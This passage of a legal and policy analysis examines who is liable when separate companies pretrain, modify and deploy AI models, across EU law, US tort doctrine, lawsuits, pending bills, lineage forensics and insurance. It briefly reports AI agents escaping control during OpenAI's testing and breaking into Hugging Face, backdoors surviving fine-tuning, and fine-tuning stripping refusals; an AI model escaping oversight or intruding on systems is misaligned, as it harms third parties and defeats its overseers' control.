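For a coding agent like Composer 2, the main obstacle to a claim is the type of harm. Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work or for any data used for work, even if they also use the data privately. A hospital couldn't claim if the agent wiped its patient records, but a hobbyist could claim for lost family photographs unless a free backup existed.

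| | Composer 2, or a similar model released in 2027 | Company B's customer-service model |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's compute compared with the original training | About 3 times | About a millionth |
| Is the modifier a model provider under the AI Act? | Very likely | Almost certainly not |
| Could the modifier be liable under the Directive? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the Directive cover the harm in the example? | No, if the agent deletes a business's data | Probably, if the advice injures a customer |

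The Act therefore applies to Cursor, whose business customers are mostly not covered by the Directive, but not to B, whose customers are covered. Businesses can still sue under contracts or national negligence law, but they usually have to prove more than they would under the Directive.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from model providers, test their models, order them to withdraw a model and fine them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and under the guidelines the higher figure applies. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

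Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office also opened a channel for downstream providers, the companies that build on a model, to complain about the model provider's documentation or security. This could help a company that modifies a model but has no bargaining power over its supplier.

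*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. Three civil-society groups urged it to follow up its requests, if necessary with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what companies report about their compute. The one-third rule depends heavily on these reports. Companies choose how to estimate their compute, and the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error.

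Separate ownership also divides supervision between regulators. Under the July amendment, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same corporate group made both the system and its model, except in areas such as critical infrastructure. Otherwise, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority usually supervises the system. Because SpaceX bought Cursor, the AI Office would generally oversee both a SpaceXAI model and a Cursor product built on it. If Airbnb offers its Qwen-based assistant in Europe, the AI Office would oversee Alibaba's model and a national authority would oversee the assistant.

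Many of those authorities started late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would act as their contact point, although the deadline had passed the previous August. A regulator may therefore not be ready to investigate a fault that passes from a model into a product.

The Product Liability Directive has a similar problem, because each country has to write it into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria passes its law, its courts will have to apply the old one, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows.

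In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence easier to prove, which would have helped with claims the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why some politicians want to revive it. Hugging Face is a company, so it can't claim under the Product Liability Directive, and most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

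In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the rules to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the July amendment, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. The Act's high-risk duties will not take effect for another year.

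## Who answers under American law

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so someone hurt by a modified model would have to rely mainly on state tort law. Judges developed most of that law for machines, cars and medicines. When several companies made a product in turn, who pays usually depends on two doctrines: one covers when a component's maker is liable for the finished product, and the other covers when a later change relieves the original maker of liability. The closest precedents involve car seats and meat grinders, because courts have hardly begun to apply either doctrine to AI.

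### When the maker of a part answers for the whole

Many state courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts on components. A company that supplies a defective part is liable if the defect causes the injury, so a firm that sells cracked brake discs is liable for the crashes they cause, even though another company built the car. A company that supplies a sound part normally isn't liable, but it can be if it substantially participated in building the part into the product and the combination made the product dangerous. The rule reflects what each company can know, since a switch maker can't study every machine its switch might go into, while the company assembling a machine knows the machine's purpose.

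A base model with a backdoor would be a defective part, and the pretrainer would be liable if the victim could prove the backdoor caused the harm. The fragile refusals in company A's model are harder to classify. A would argue that they worked when it delivered the model. The customer who inhaled the gas would argue that a safeguard is defective if it fails as soon as a buyer does what the model was sold for. That is a good argument if A advertised the model for fine-tuning, but it has no clear precedent.

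If the model was sound, A's liability depends on how closely it worked with its customers. Moonshot would be hard to hold liable for the mistakes of a stranger who downloaded Kimi. Amazon is more exposed through Nova Forge, where it supplies checkpoints, training data and computers for a customer's own version of its model. The Restatement's commentary says that technical advice alone isn't substantial participation, but a pretrainer whose engineers redesign a customer's training would risk liability. So the doctrine can discourage pretrainers from giving help that would make a modified model safer.

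### When a later change frees the original maker

Under an older Restatement rule, strict liability applies only if the product reaches its user without substantial change. New York's highest court applied a strong version of the rule in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). Reed-Prentice had sold a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept hands away from the moving parts. The buyer cut a hole in the gate so that the machine could run continuously, and a worker's hand went through the hole. Although Reed-Prentice knew that its customer wanted to run the machine this way, the court held that a maker isn't responsible when somebody else destroys a key safety feature, however foreseeable the change.

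Refusals are a safety feature of a model, and fine-tuning can weaken them. Under the New York rule, company B's training would probably defeat a claim that A had designed the model badly. It wouldn't matter that B weakened the refusals by accident, because the rule depends on the change, whatever the motive.

New York has since limited the rule in two ways that matter for AI. In a 1986 case about a forklift with a removable overhead guard, the same court said that a maper may be liable if it deliberately built the product to work without the safety feature. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost part of an arm in a supermarket meat grinder after somebody had removed the guard. The court held that the maker could still have a duty to warn of the danger of removing it. A pretrainer could therefore defeat a design claim but still be liable for failing to tell B that ordinary customer-service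 data can weaken refusals. Such a warning is easy to give, and a pretrainer that has read the research on fine-tuning has little excuse for omitting it.

California law is stricter on the original maker. To escape liability, the maker has to show that a later change to the product was the only cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that it couldn't reasonably have been foreseen. A publisher of open weights expects people to retrain them, so this defence would rarely succeed.

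Neither version of the rule protects a pretrainer when the change didn't cause the injury. If Kimi had contained a backdoor that survived everything Cursor did to make Composer 2, Moonshot couldn't have avoided liability by pointing out that Cursor had updated every parameter. The victim would still have had to show that the backdoor came from Moonshot.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The only well-known American ruling on a company further up an AI chain comes from a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app from the start-up Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the start-up, its two founders and Google.

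Google didn't run the app. According to Garcia's complaint, the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational model. Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left that November to start their own company. In 2023 Google began supplying it with cloud computing, and in August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the start-up's model and brought both founders back.

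The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a court must assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decide only whether they would make a valid case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of Garcia's claims continue, including strict product liability, negligence and failure to warn. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge dismissed only the claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress.

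The judge first said that Google would not have supplied a component if the start-up had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public. This limit protects a company that publishes its research, but it protects a publisher of open weights much less, because the weights themselves run inside the finished product.

But Garcia also alleged that Google had first built the underlying model, that it had contributed intellectual property to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. The judge decided that this much involvement could count as substantial participation. She contrasted it with an earlier Florida case in which Johnson Controls had designed car seats with Saturn. That work did not make Johnson Controls a participant in the design of the car, since most parts are designed to work inside something else.

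The reasoning is weakest on computing, because supplying chips and servers for a model is not obviously the same as helping to build that model into an app. If it is enough, companies that only host other people's models, such as Fireworks AI, could face liability too. The finding may also depend on the history between the two companies, which few pretrainers share with their customers.

The judge also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted the start-up. This claim requires that Google actually knew the start-up was distributing a defective product and gave it substantial help. Garcia relied on internal warnings from Google's researchers that people might read too much into such a model's output, and the judge thought these could show knowledge. A pretrainer's safety tests can therefore become evidence against it if it then helps a customer release a model with the same fault.

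In 2023, the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided the terrorist group ISIS by offering it the same service as everyone else. The judge distinguished Google's case from Twitter's because Google had tailored its services to the start-up's needs. A pretrainer that publishes its weights for anyone to use looks more like Twitter, while one with a custom partnership looks more like Google.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, asks whether the ruling makes any company that supplies a model for someone else's product strictly liable for resulting harm. If it does, developers might stop letting others build on their models, which would make the largest companies more dominant. This reads the order too broadly, because Garcia's theory depended on Google's participation and not just on supply. Goldman is more persuasive when he says that the evidence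 could have changed the result. Google might have shown, for example, that someone had addressed the researchers' concerns after 2021. Google told Law360 that it had not created any component of the app.

The ruling also left open whether a chatbot's words count as speech under the First Amendment. If they do, that defence could protect every company in a chain. The judge wrote only that she was "not prepared" at that stage to decide that they were speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's side, overstates this when it describes the order as finding that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires.

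In July 2025 the judge refused to let the defendants appeal early. In January 2026 they agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence about Google, and no appeals court reviewed the component theory. Other judges may find the order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### The suits against OpenAI

Most current suits are against companies that both train and deploy their models. In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases over ChatGPT, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI released it without enough testing. Because OpenAI runs every stage, nobody needs to decide whether the fault arose in pretraining, post-training or the product.

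The cases could still settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which matters to separated companies. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". If the court agrees, strict product liability may not apply to it, and the component doctrine would be hard to use against the supplier of a hosted model. In Garcia's case, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Goldman argues that this distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. Downloaded weights look more like a product than a hosted chatbot does, so open-weight publishers might face stricter liability than companies that host their models.

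A plaintiff in a design case often has to describe a safer design that the company could have used. That is difficult because, as the National Law Review points out, developers themselves say they can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. If two companies had trained the model, the plaintiff might also have to say whose training should have been different.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of using a flawed environment, with safeguards left off or removed, to test models it knew were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its precautions. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so this case won't divide blame between separate companies either.

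*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* relies on claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, which don't require anyone to have sold a product. Such claims could therefore apply to a post-training company whose agents escaped during reinforcement learning, before it had released anything. The pretraining company would have a good defense if it knew nothing of the experiment, but a weaker one if it had supplied a version without safeguards for that purpose or had made misleading claims about the base model's safety.

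California wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count many more violations, for instance one for each misleading statement, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. Penalties go to the government, not to a victim like Hugging Face.

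### The test in California's vetoed bill

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have set a threshold for when a fine-tuned model stops being the original developer's responsibility. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned such a model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result was a "derivative" of the original model, and the original developer kept its duties.

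The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor any derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It also had to be able to shut down every copy it controlled. The shutdown rule did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, but the developer still owed a duty of care for them.

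California's line of 3 × 10²⁵ operations is close to Europe's one-third rule for a model that only just qualifies, since it is 30% of 10²⁶. The two rules differ more for larger models because California's figure is fixed. If the base model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a modifier would reach California's line at 6% of the original compute and Europe's at 33%.

SB 1047 also assigned responsibility in the cases that the European rule misses. If A's model had been large enough, B's customer-service version would have remained a derivative of it, and A would have had to consider what such fine-tuning might do. But the duty covered only catastrophes, so it would not have helped the hardware shop's customer, and it did nothing to make B test its version.

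Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost and ignored where people used them. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. Publishers of open weights objected that they would have to answer for changes they couldn't see or stop.

### The state laws now in force

A year later, California passed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions before making it available, and must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe their risk assessments. The state can fine these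 larger developers up to $1 million for each violation.

California's SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law. It sets no minimum safety standard and gives an injured person no new right to sue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will also affect how other governments regulate frontier AI.

A pretrainer has to report again when it releases a substantially modified version of its own frontier model. Whether another company has to report after modifying the model depends on how the law counts compute. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model. But the definition of a developer also depends on how much compute the company itself used, so a modifier probably can't reach 10²⁶ operations just by starting from a large base model.

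On this reading, California's law probably doesn't cover Cursor. If Cursor used three times as much compute on Composer 2 as went into Kimi, Kimi would have needed more than 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations for Cursor to pass 10²⁶. That seems unlikely given Kimi's published size and the amount of its training data. Moonshot wouldn't be covered either. Europe's proportional rule very likely covers Cursor, while California's fixed one appears to cover no company in the chain. Company B, which used a millionth of the original compute, has no duties under either rule.

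A less noticed California statute, Assembly Bill 316, is more useful to victims. Under it, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A, B and C therefore can't blame the model, but they can blame one another, because the statute still allows ordinary arguments about causation, foreseeability and shares of fault.

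New York's governor signed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, focuses on large developers' safety plans and incident reports.

### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

Congress has not enacted a general law on frontier AI. The bipartisan Senate push for civil and criminal liability came on 30 September 2026, according to Law360. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more detailed proposals that followed or changed that autumn. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

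The sponsors of these rules present them as applying to frontier developers, not to chains of companies. When one company trains a model and another modifies it, which companies the rules cover will therefore depend largely on how they define a developer and a new model. The last column of the table gives the most likely answer.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 | One company trains, another modifies |
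|---|---|---|---|
| Senate push | Civil and criminal liability for misuse | A call for legislation | Pretrainer as maker, deployer as user, modifier perhaps as both |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and safety standards; developers liable to third parties | Discussion draft | Pretrainer for the base model; modifier if it counts as a developer |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a model's release | Introduced in the Senate | Whoever releases a model that needs approval, which could include a heavily modified one |
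| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Before the House | Mostly large pretrainers; a small modifier is likely to escape |

The Senate push has the widest reach, but a phrase like "makers and users" doesn't divide responsibility among the makers. Criminal liability would be especially hard to apply to company A, because it would normally have to know, or at least recklessly ignore, what its customers were doing.

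The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious proposal. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft was out by early December. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them, so testing could begin before a break-in like the one in July. Under the outline, companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and the government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

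The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that "their" models take against third parties. This would help a company in Hugging Face's position, but it might not help the hardware shop's customer, who was using the assistant and so may not count as a third party. When several companies have worked on a model, it is hard to decide whose model it is. If Composer 2 broke into a stranger's computer, Cursor would be an obvious candidate for liability, since it did most of the training. Moonshot would be one too if the law treated every version of Kimi as still Moonshot's. Congress could settle this with a compute threshold like SB 1047's, or by making the last company to train the model liable to the victim and letting it recover a share from the others.

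Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which independent organisations check the models. Each licence would cover a particular version, so the system would need a rule, as aircraft certification does, for how large a change requires new approval. If every fine-tuned version needed approval, thousands of small companies would have to wait for it. If only large training runs did, B could remove the refusals from an approved model without new approval.

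Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original bill in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it set duties that varied with the developer's size, including audits and incident reports, and aimed to replace differing state rules. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Rules based on size spare small companies that modify models the heavier duties, but a small company can undo a large company's safeguards for a few dollars.

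A law's timing may matter as much as its wording. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, as Hashim and colleagues point out, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. By comparison, Cursor released Composer 2 and its successor two months apart. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

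## Tracing the harm and finding someone who can pay

A right to sue does little to help someone who can't find out who made the model, or whose damages are owed by a company with no money. The hardware shop's customer knows only company C, whose name is on the website. To recover anything from A or B, the customer has to find out that the company was involved, persuade a jury that it was at fault, and then collect the money.

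### Finding the companies behind a model

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to map which organisations supply, fund or own one another. The researchers started with 36 large model developers and searched for news, press releases and company blogs about each, month by month from November 2022. A language model then extracted relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After the researchers dropped rarely mentioned names, the map had 4,520 organisations and about 37,000 links. They checked a sample of 50 relationships by hand and found that 45 were correct and one had the wrong status. They couldn't check the other four.

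The links cluster around a few companies. Cen and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's share of the links. Ten equal companies would score 10 × 0.1², or 0.1, and dividing 1 by that score gives back the ten. For links concerning AI models the score was 0.036, so the 1,204 companies in that part of the map were about as concentrated as 28 equal ones. This is only a rough guide, because the search began with large developers and counted links rather than money. Still, it suggests that a victim who had to guess the pretrainer would have fairly few candidates.

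The map would rarely show which candidate was the right one. It leaves out private deals, and about 80% of its links, counted month by month, are each supported by a single document. It also shows relationships between organisations, but not which model was derived from which.

Hugging Face's website comes closer to a family tree, because developers who publish a model there can name the one they started from. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) collected records of 2,556,240 models and traced a parent for 750,495 of them (29%). The cleaned data formed a network of 685,139 models, 44% of them in one connected group that includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and an early Qwen model. Only 29,286 models in the network (about 4%) had both a parent and descendants, so most documented chains are short.

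Many chains are undocumented. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that naming a parent is optional and that nobody verifies the answer. It cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the models on the site named no parent, though some of those are presumably original. A private model such as B's wouldn't appear there. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) also found that the descriptions of related models grew less alike with each generation between them, so a pretrainer's warning may not reach the people who use a distant descendant.

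### What the weights can prove

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays much closer to its parent than to an independently trained model. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares weights from the same positions in two models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it takes around two minutes and reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. They tested it on 15 models whose developers had documented the parent, using eight possible base models. It found the right parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the eight, and produced no false matches.

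The tool can also estimate how much of each model went into a merged model, which is made by blending the weights of several others. If a merge is 60% one model and 40% another, and a particular weight is 10 in the first and 20 in the second, it should be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20, or 14, in the merge. The tool finds the proportions that best fit about half a million such weights. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. But a court shouldn't treat these proportions as shares of the blame, because a model that makes up 10% of a merge could still have contributed the backdoor.

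This kind of evidence has other limits. It can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's output without copying any weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin may be able to disguise the weights. And the customer can't run the test while the weights are on a private server, unless a court orders the company to hand them over.

Harm is also harder to trace when a model from the middle of the chain is missing. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) works out which model came from which, but it assumes that the investigator has every model in the tree and that each has only one parent. If B has deleted its version, an investigator might link C's assistant directly to A's model and never learn that B was involved.

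Someone also has to run the test and be believed. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat it. A regulator with the power to demand weights could settle such a dispute fairly quickly.

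Splitting the stages among separate companies creates the problem of an unknown parent. When one company runs every stage, a victim has only one developer to name.

### The accountability horizon

Even a company inside the chain may not know who else is in it. It normally knows its own suppliers and customers, because it has contracts with them, but it may know very little about the companies beyond them. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh called this limit the accountability horizon in 2023. For example, the company that deploys a model may know which company post-trained it but have no idea where the pretraining company's data came from or what that company's tests found.

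*Position is Power* (2025) shows how system prompts, a company's standing instructions to a model, can obscure the cause of a harmful answer. Each company in a chain can add its own instructions, and usually can't see what the others have added. Suppose B tells the model never to send customers away without an answer, and C tells it to recommend products that are in stock. Each instruction is reasonable, but together they might lead the model to recommend a dangerous mixture. Neither company could find the cause by reading only its own instructions.

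Confidentiality keeps companies from seeing as far along the supply chain as they could. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suppliers probably withhold what they know about risks mostly for commercial reasons. Other risks appear only when several companies' work is combined, so there may be no warning to pass on.

A lawsuit can reveal more of the supply chain, one company at a time. The customer sues C, gets a court to order disclosure of C's contract with B, and then does the same with B. Each step costs money, and a supplier in another country may ignore the order. The Superfund-style rule would help because the companies would have to explain their contributions. Common ownership would remove the contracts that get in the way, but it doesn't guarantee that people share what they know, as OpenAI's handling of its early warnings showed.

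### Deepfake models and their anonymous makers

When Cursor didn't name its base model, everyone still knew that Cursor had modified it. When people adapt image models to make deepfakes, the base model is usually easy to identify, but whoever modified it is not.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants designed to produce pictures of identifiable people on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site where people share image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of these variants, 96% targeted women, and many showed signs of being intended for making sexual images without consent. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

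Most people who make variants use low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the base model unchanged. Hawkins found that this can require only 20 pictures of the target, 15 minutes, and a graphics card that fits in a home computer.

The base models were Stable Diffusion and Flux, so a victim can name the companies that pretrained them. The person who made the variant and the person who used it to make the picture are much harder to find. They may be different people, the variant's maker may have given the website only a username, and the picture doesn't necessarily show which variant produced it. The website is easier to reach, and it may have records of who uploaded the variant. It can also take the variant down, but other people may have copies by then.

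The people who modified the model are hard to find because the pretrainer published the weights, not because separate companies ran the stages. A company that ran every stage and then published its weights would have the same trouble finding them. If the pretrainer had kept the weights on its own computers, it would have had an account for each modifier and could have closed it.

### How jurors divide the blame

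Once a victim has found the companies, a jury may have to divide the fault among them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this with 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and an AI that deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

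Among the 190 participants who passed a reading check on both cases, 36% blamed the AI system itself in at least one. When they had to move that blame elsewhere, they gave some of it to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers (73%), rather than giving it all to the deployer. Part of this is arithmetic, because removing one party and keeping the others in proportion raises everyone else's share. After allowing for that, 26 of 95 answers (27%) still moved extra blame to the victim or the user.

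Three participants illustrate the difference. At first, all three assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The table applies their second answers to a loss of $100,000, assuming the user has no money and the victim's share of the fault reduces the award.

| Second answer: victim, deployer, user | Victim collects if each defendant owes only its own share | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
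|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% (deployer takes all the AI's blame) | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% (everyone's share grows in proportion) | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% (extra blame for victim and user) | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the victim if a user can't pay, but not if a jury blames the victim. In 23 of the 97 answers, the blame taken off the AI shifted only to the victim.

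Nguyen and colleagues tested one objection to the rule, that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. They taught some participants a rule of this kind and showed them how much each party would owe as they entered their percentages. Learning about joint and several liability made participants only 0.6 percentage points more likely to put any fault on the deployer (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 7.5). Across all four rules they tested, the average shift in the victim's favour was 3.9 points. However, one participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51%, exactly the level at which the rule would make it liable for the user's share too.

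Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could apply joint and several liability to companies and users who are careless with generative AI, without much risk that jurors would abuse it. The experiment gives this proposal some support, but the confidence interval includes effects large enough to matter to defendants. The participants also decided without hearing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors.

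The experiment had only one AI company in each case. Nguyen and colleagues expect a separate developer and deployer to settle their shares by contract. That is realistic for Amazon and a Nova Forge customer, but much less so for a publisher of open weights and a stranger who downloads them. Even with a single company, jurors could still shift the AI's blame to the user or the victim. California law stops defendants from arguing in court that the AI acted autonomously, but jurors may think of that argument themselves.

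### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the start-up behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits contributed, but the company was also spending more than it earned. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media, says the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

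Character.AI had more than $50 million of debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), names two winning bidders. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million for the app, brand and AI models. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims against others. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

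A bankruptcy filing stops most lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims normally rank with its other unsecured creditors, behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. They usually can't recover money from the buyer either. The court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows, so the buyer would generally get the app without the old liabilities.

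That leaves about $45 million in cash from the sales. Suppose, with invented figures, that $20 million of it remains for unsecured creditors with $80 million in valid claims. Each would receive 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $4 million claim would get $1 million. Bot Mutiny found no explanation in the early filings it reviewed of how the court would treat the lawsuits. The terms of January's settlements are secret, so outsiders also can't tell whether the company still owes those families money.

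Claimants also need the company's records. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that forty-two state attorneys general moved to block the sale over children's privacy. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the standard contract for bidders had left out all nine conditions the states wanted. The company now says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18 to the buyer. That protects children's privacy, but a family suing over a child's death would need somebody to preserve the chat history as evidence.

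A second company in the chain can help these claimants. Garcia was able to sue Google as well as the start-up, and Google can afford to pay. But Character.AI later cut its costs by post-training open-weight models instead of developing its own. If one of those later versions harmed someone, the only solvent company further up the chain might be one that had merely published the weights, and it would be much harder to hold liable than Google.

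Bankruptcy would also remain a problem if one company did everything. Character.AI got into financial trouble while it was still developing its own models. A victim is better off with a rich pretrainer behind a poor deployer than with a poor company that runs every stage, provided the law lets the victim collect damages from the pretrainer.

### What contracts and insurance cover

A deployer that can't pay might hope to recover the money from its supplier, but open-weight licences are usually written to prevent this. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both disclaim liability for damage. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, and Alibaba chose it for many Qwen models. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models also requires users to indemnify Meta, or cover its losses, if somebody else sues Meta over how they used the model. Meta could then claim its losses from the modifier, but would recover nothing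 from one that had gone bankrupt.

Companies that rent out their models have offered business customers somewhat more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to defend them against copyright claims over a model's output, but that promise doesn't cover an injury to one of C's customers from poisonous gas. Their standard terms have also limited most other claims to about a year's fees. If C paid $40,000 a year for its model and owed the injured customer $500,000, such a limit would let it recover at most $40,000, even if the model was the sole cause of the injury. A large business customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

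Liability insurance can be worth more to a victim than the company's own money, because the insurer may still pay after the company goes bankrupt. However, some insurers have started to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI from general business policies. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI products that don't perform as they should. Whether the hardware shop's insurer would pay therefore depends on the clauses in the shop's policy.

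These exclusions can apply to integrated and separated companies alike. The split makes it harder to set a premium, because B's insurer also has to judge a base model that B didn't train and may not be able to inspect.

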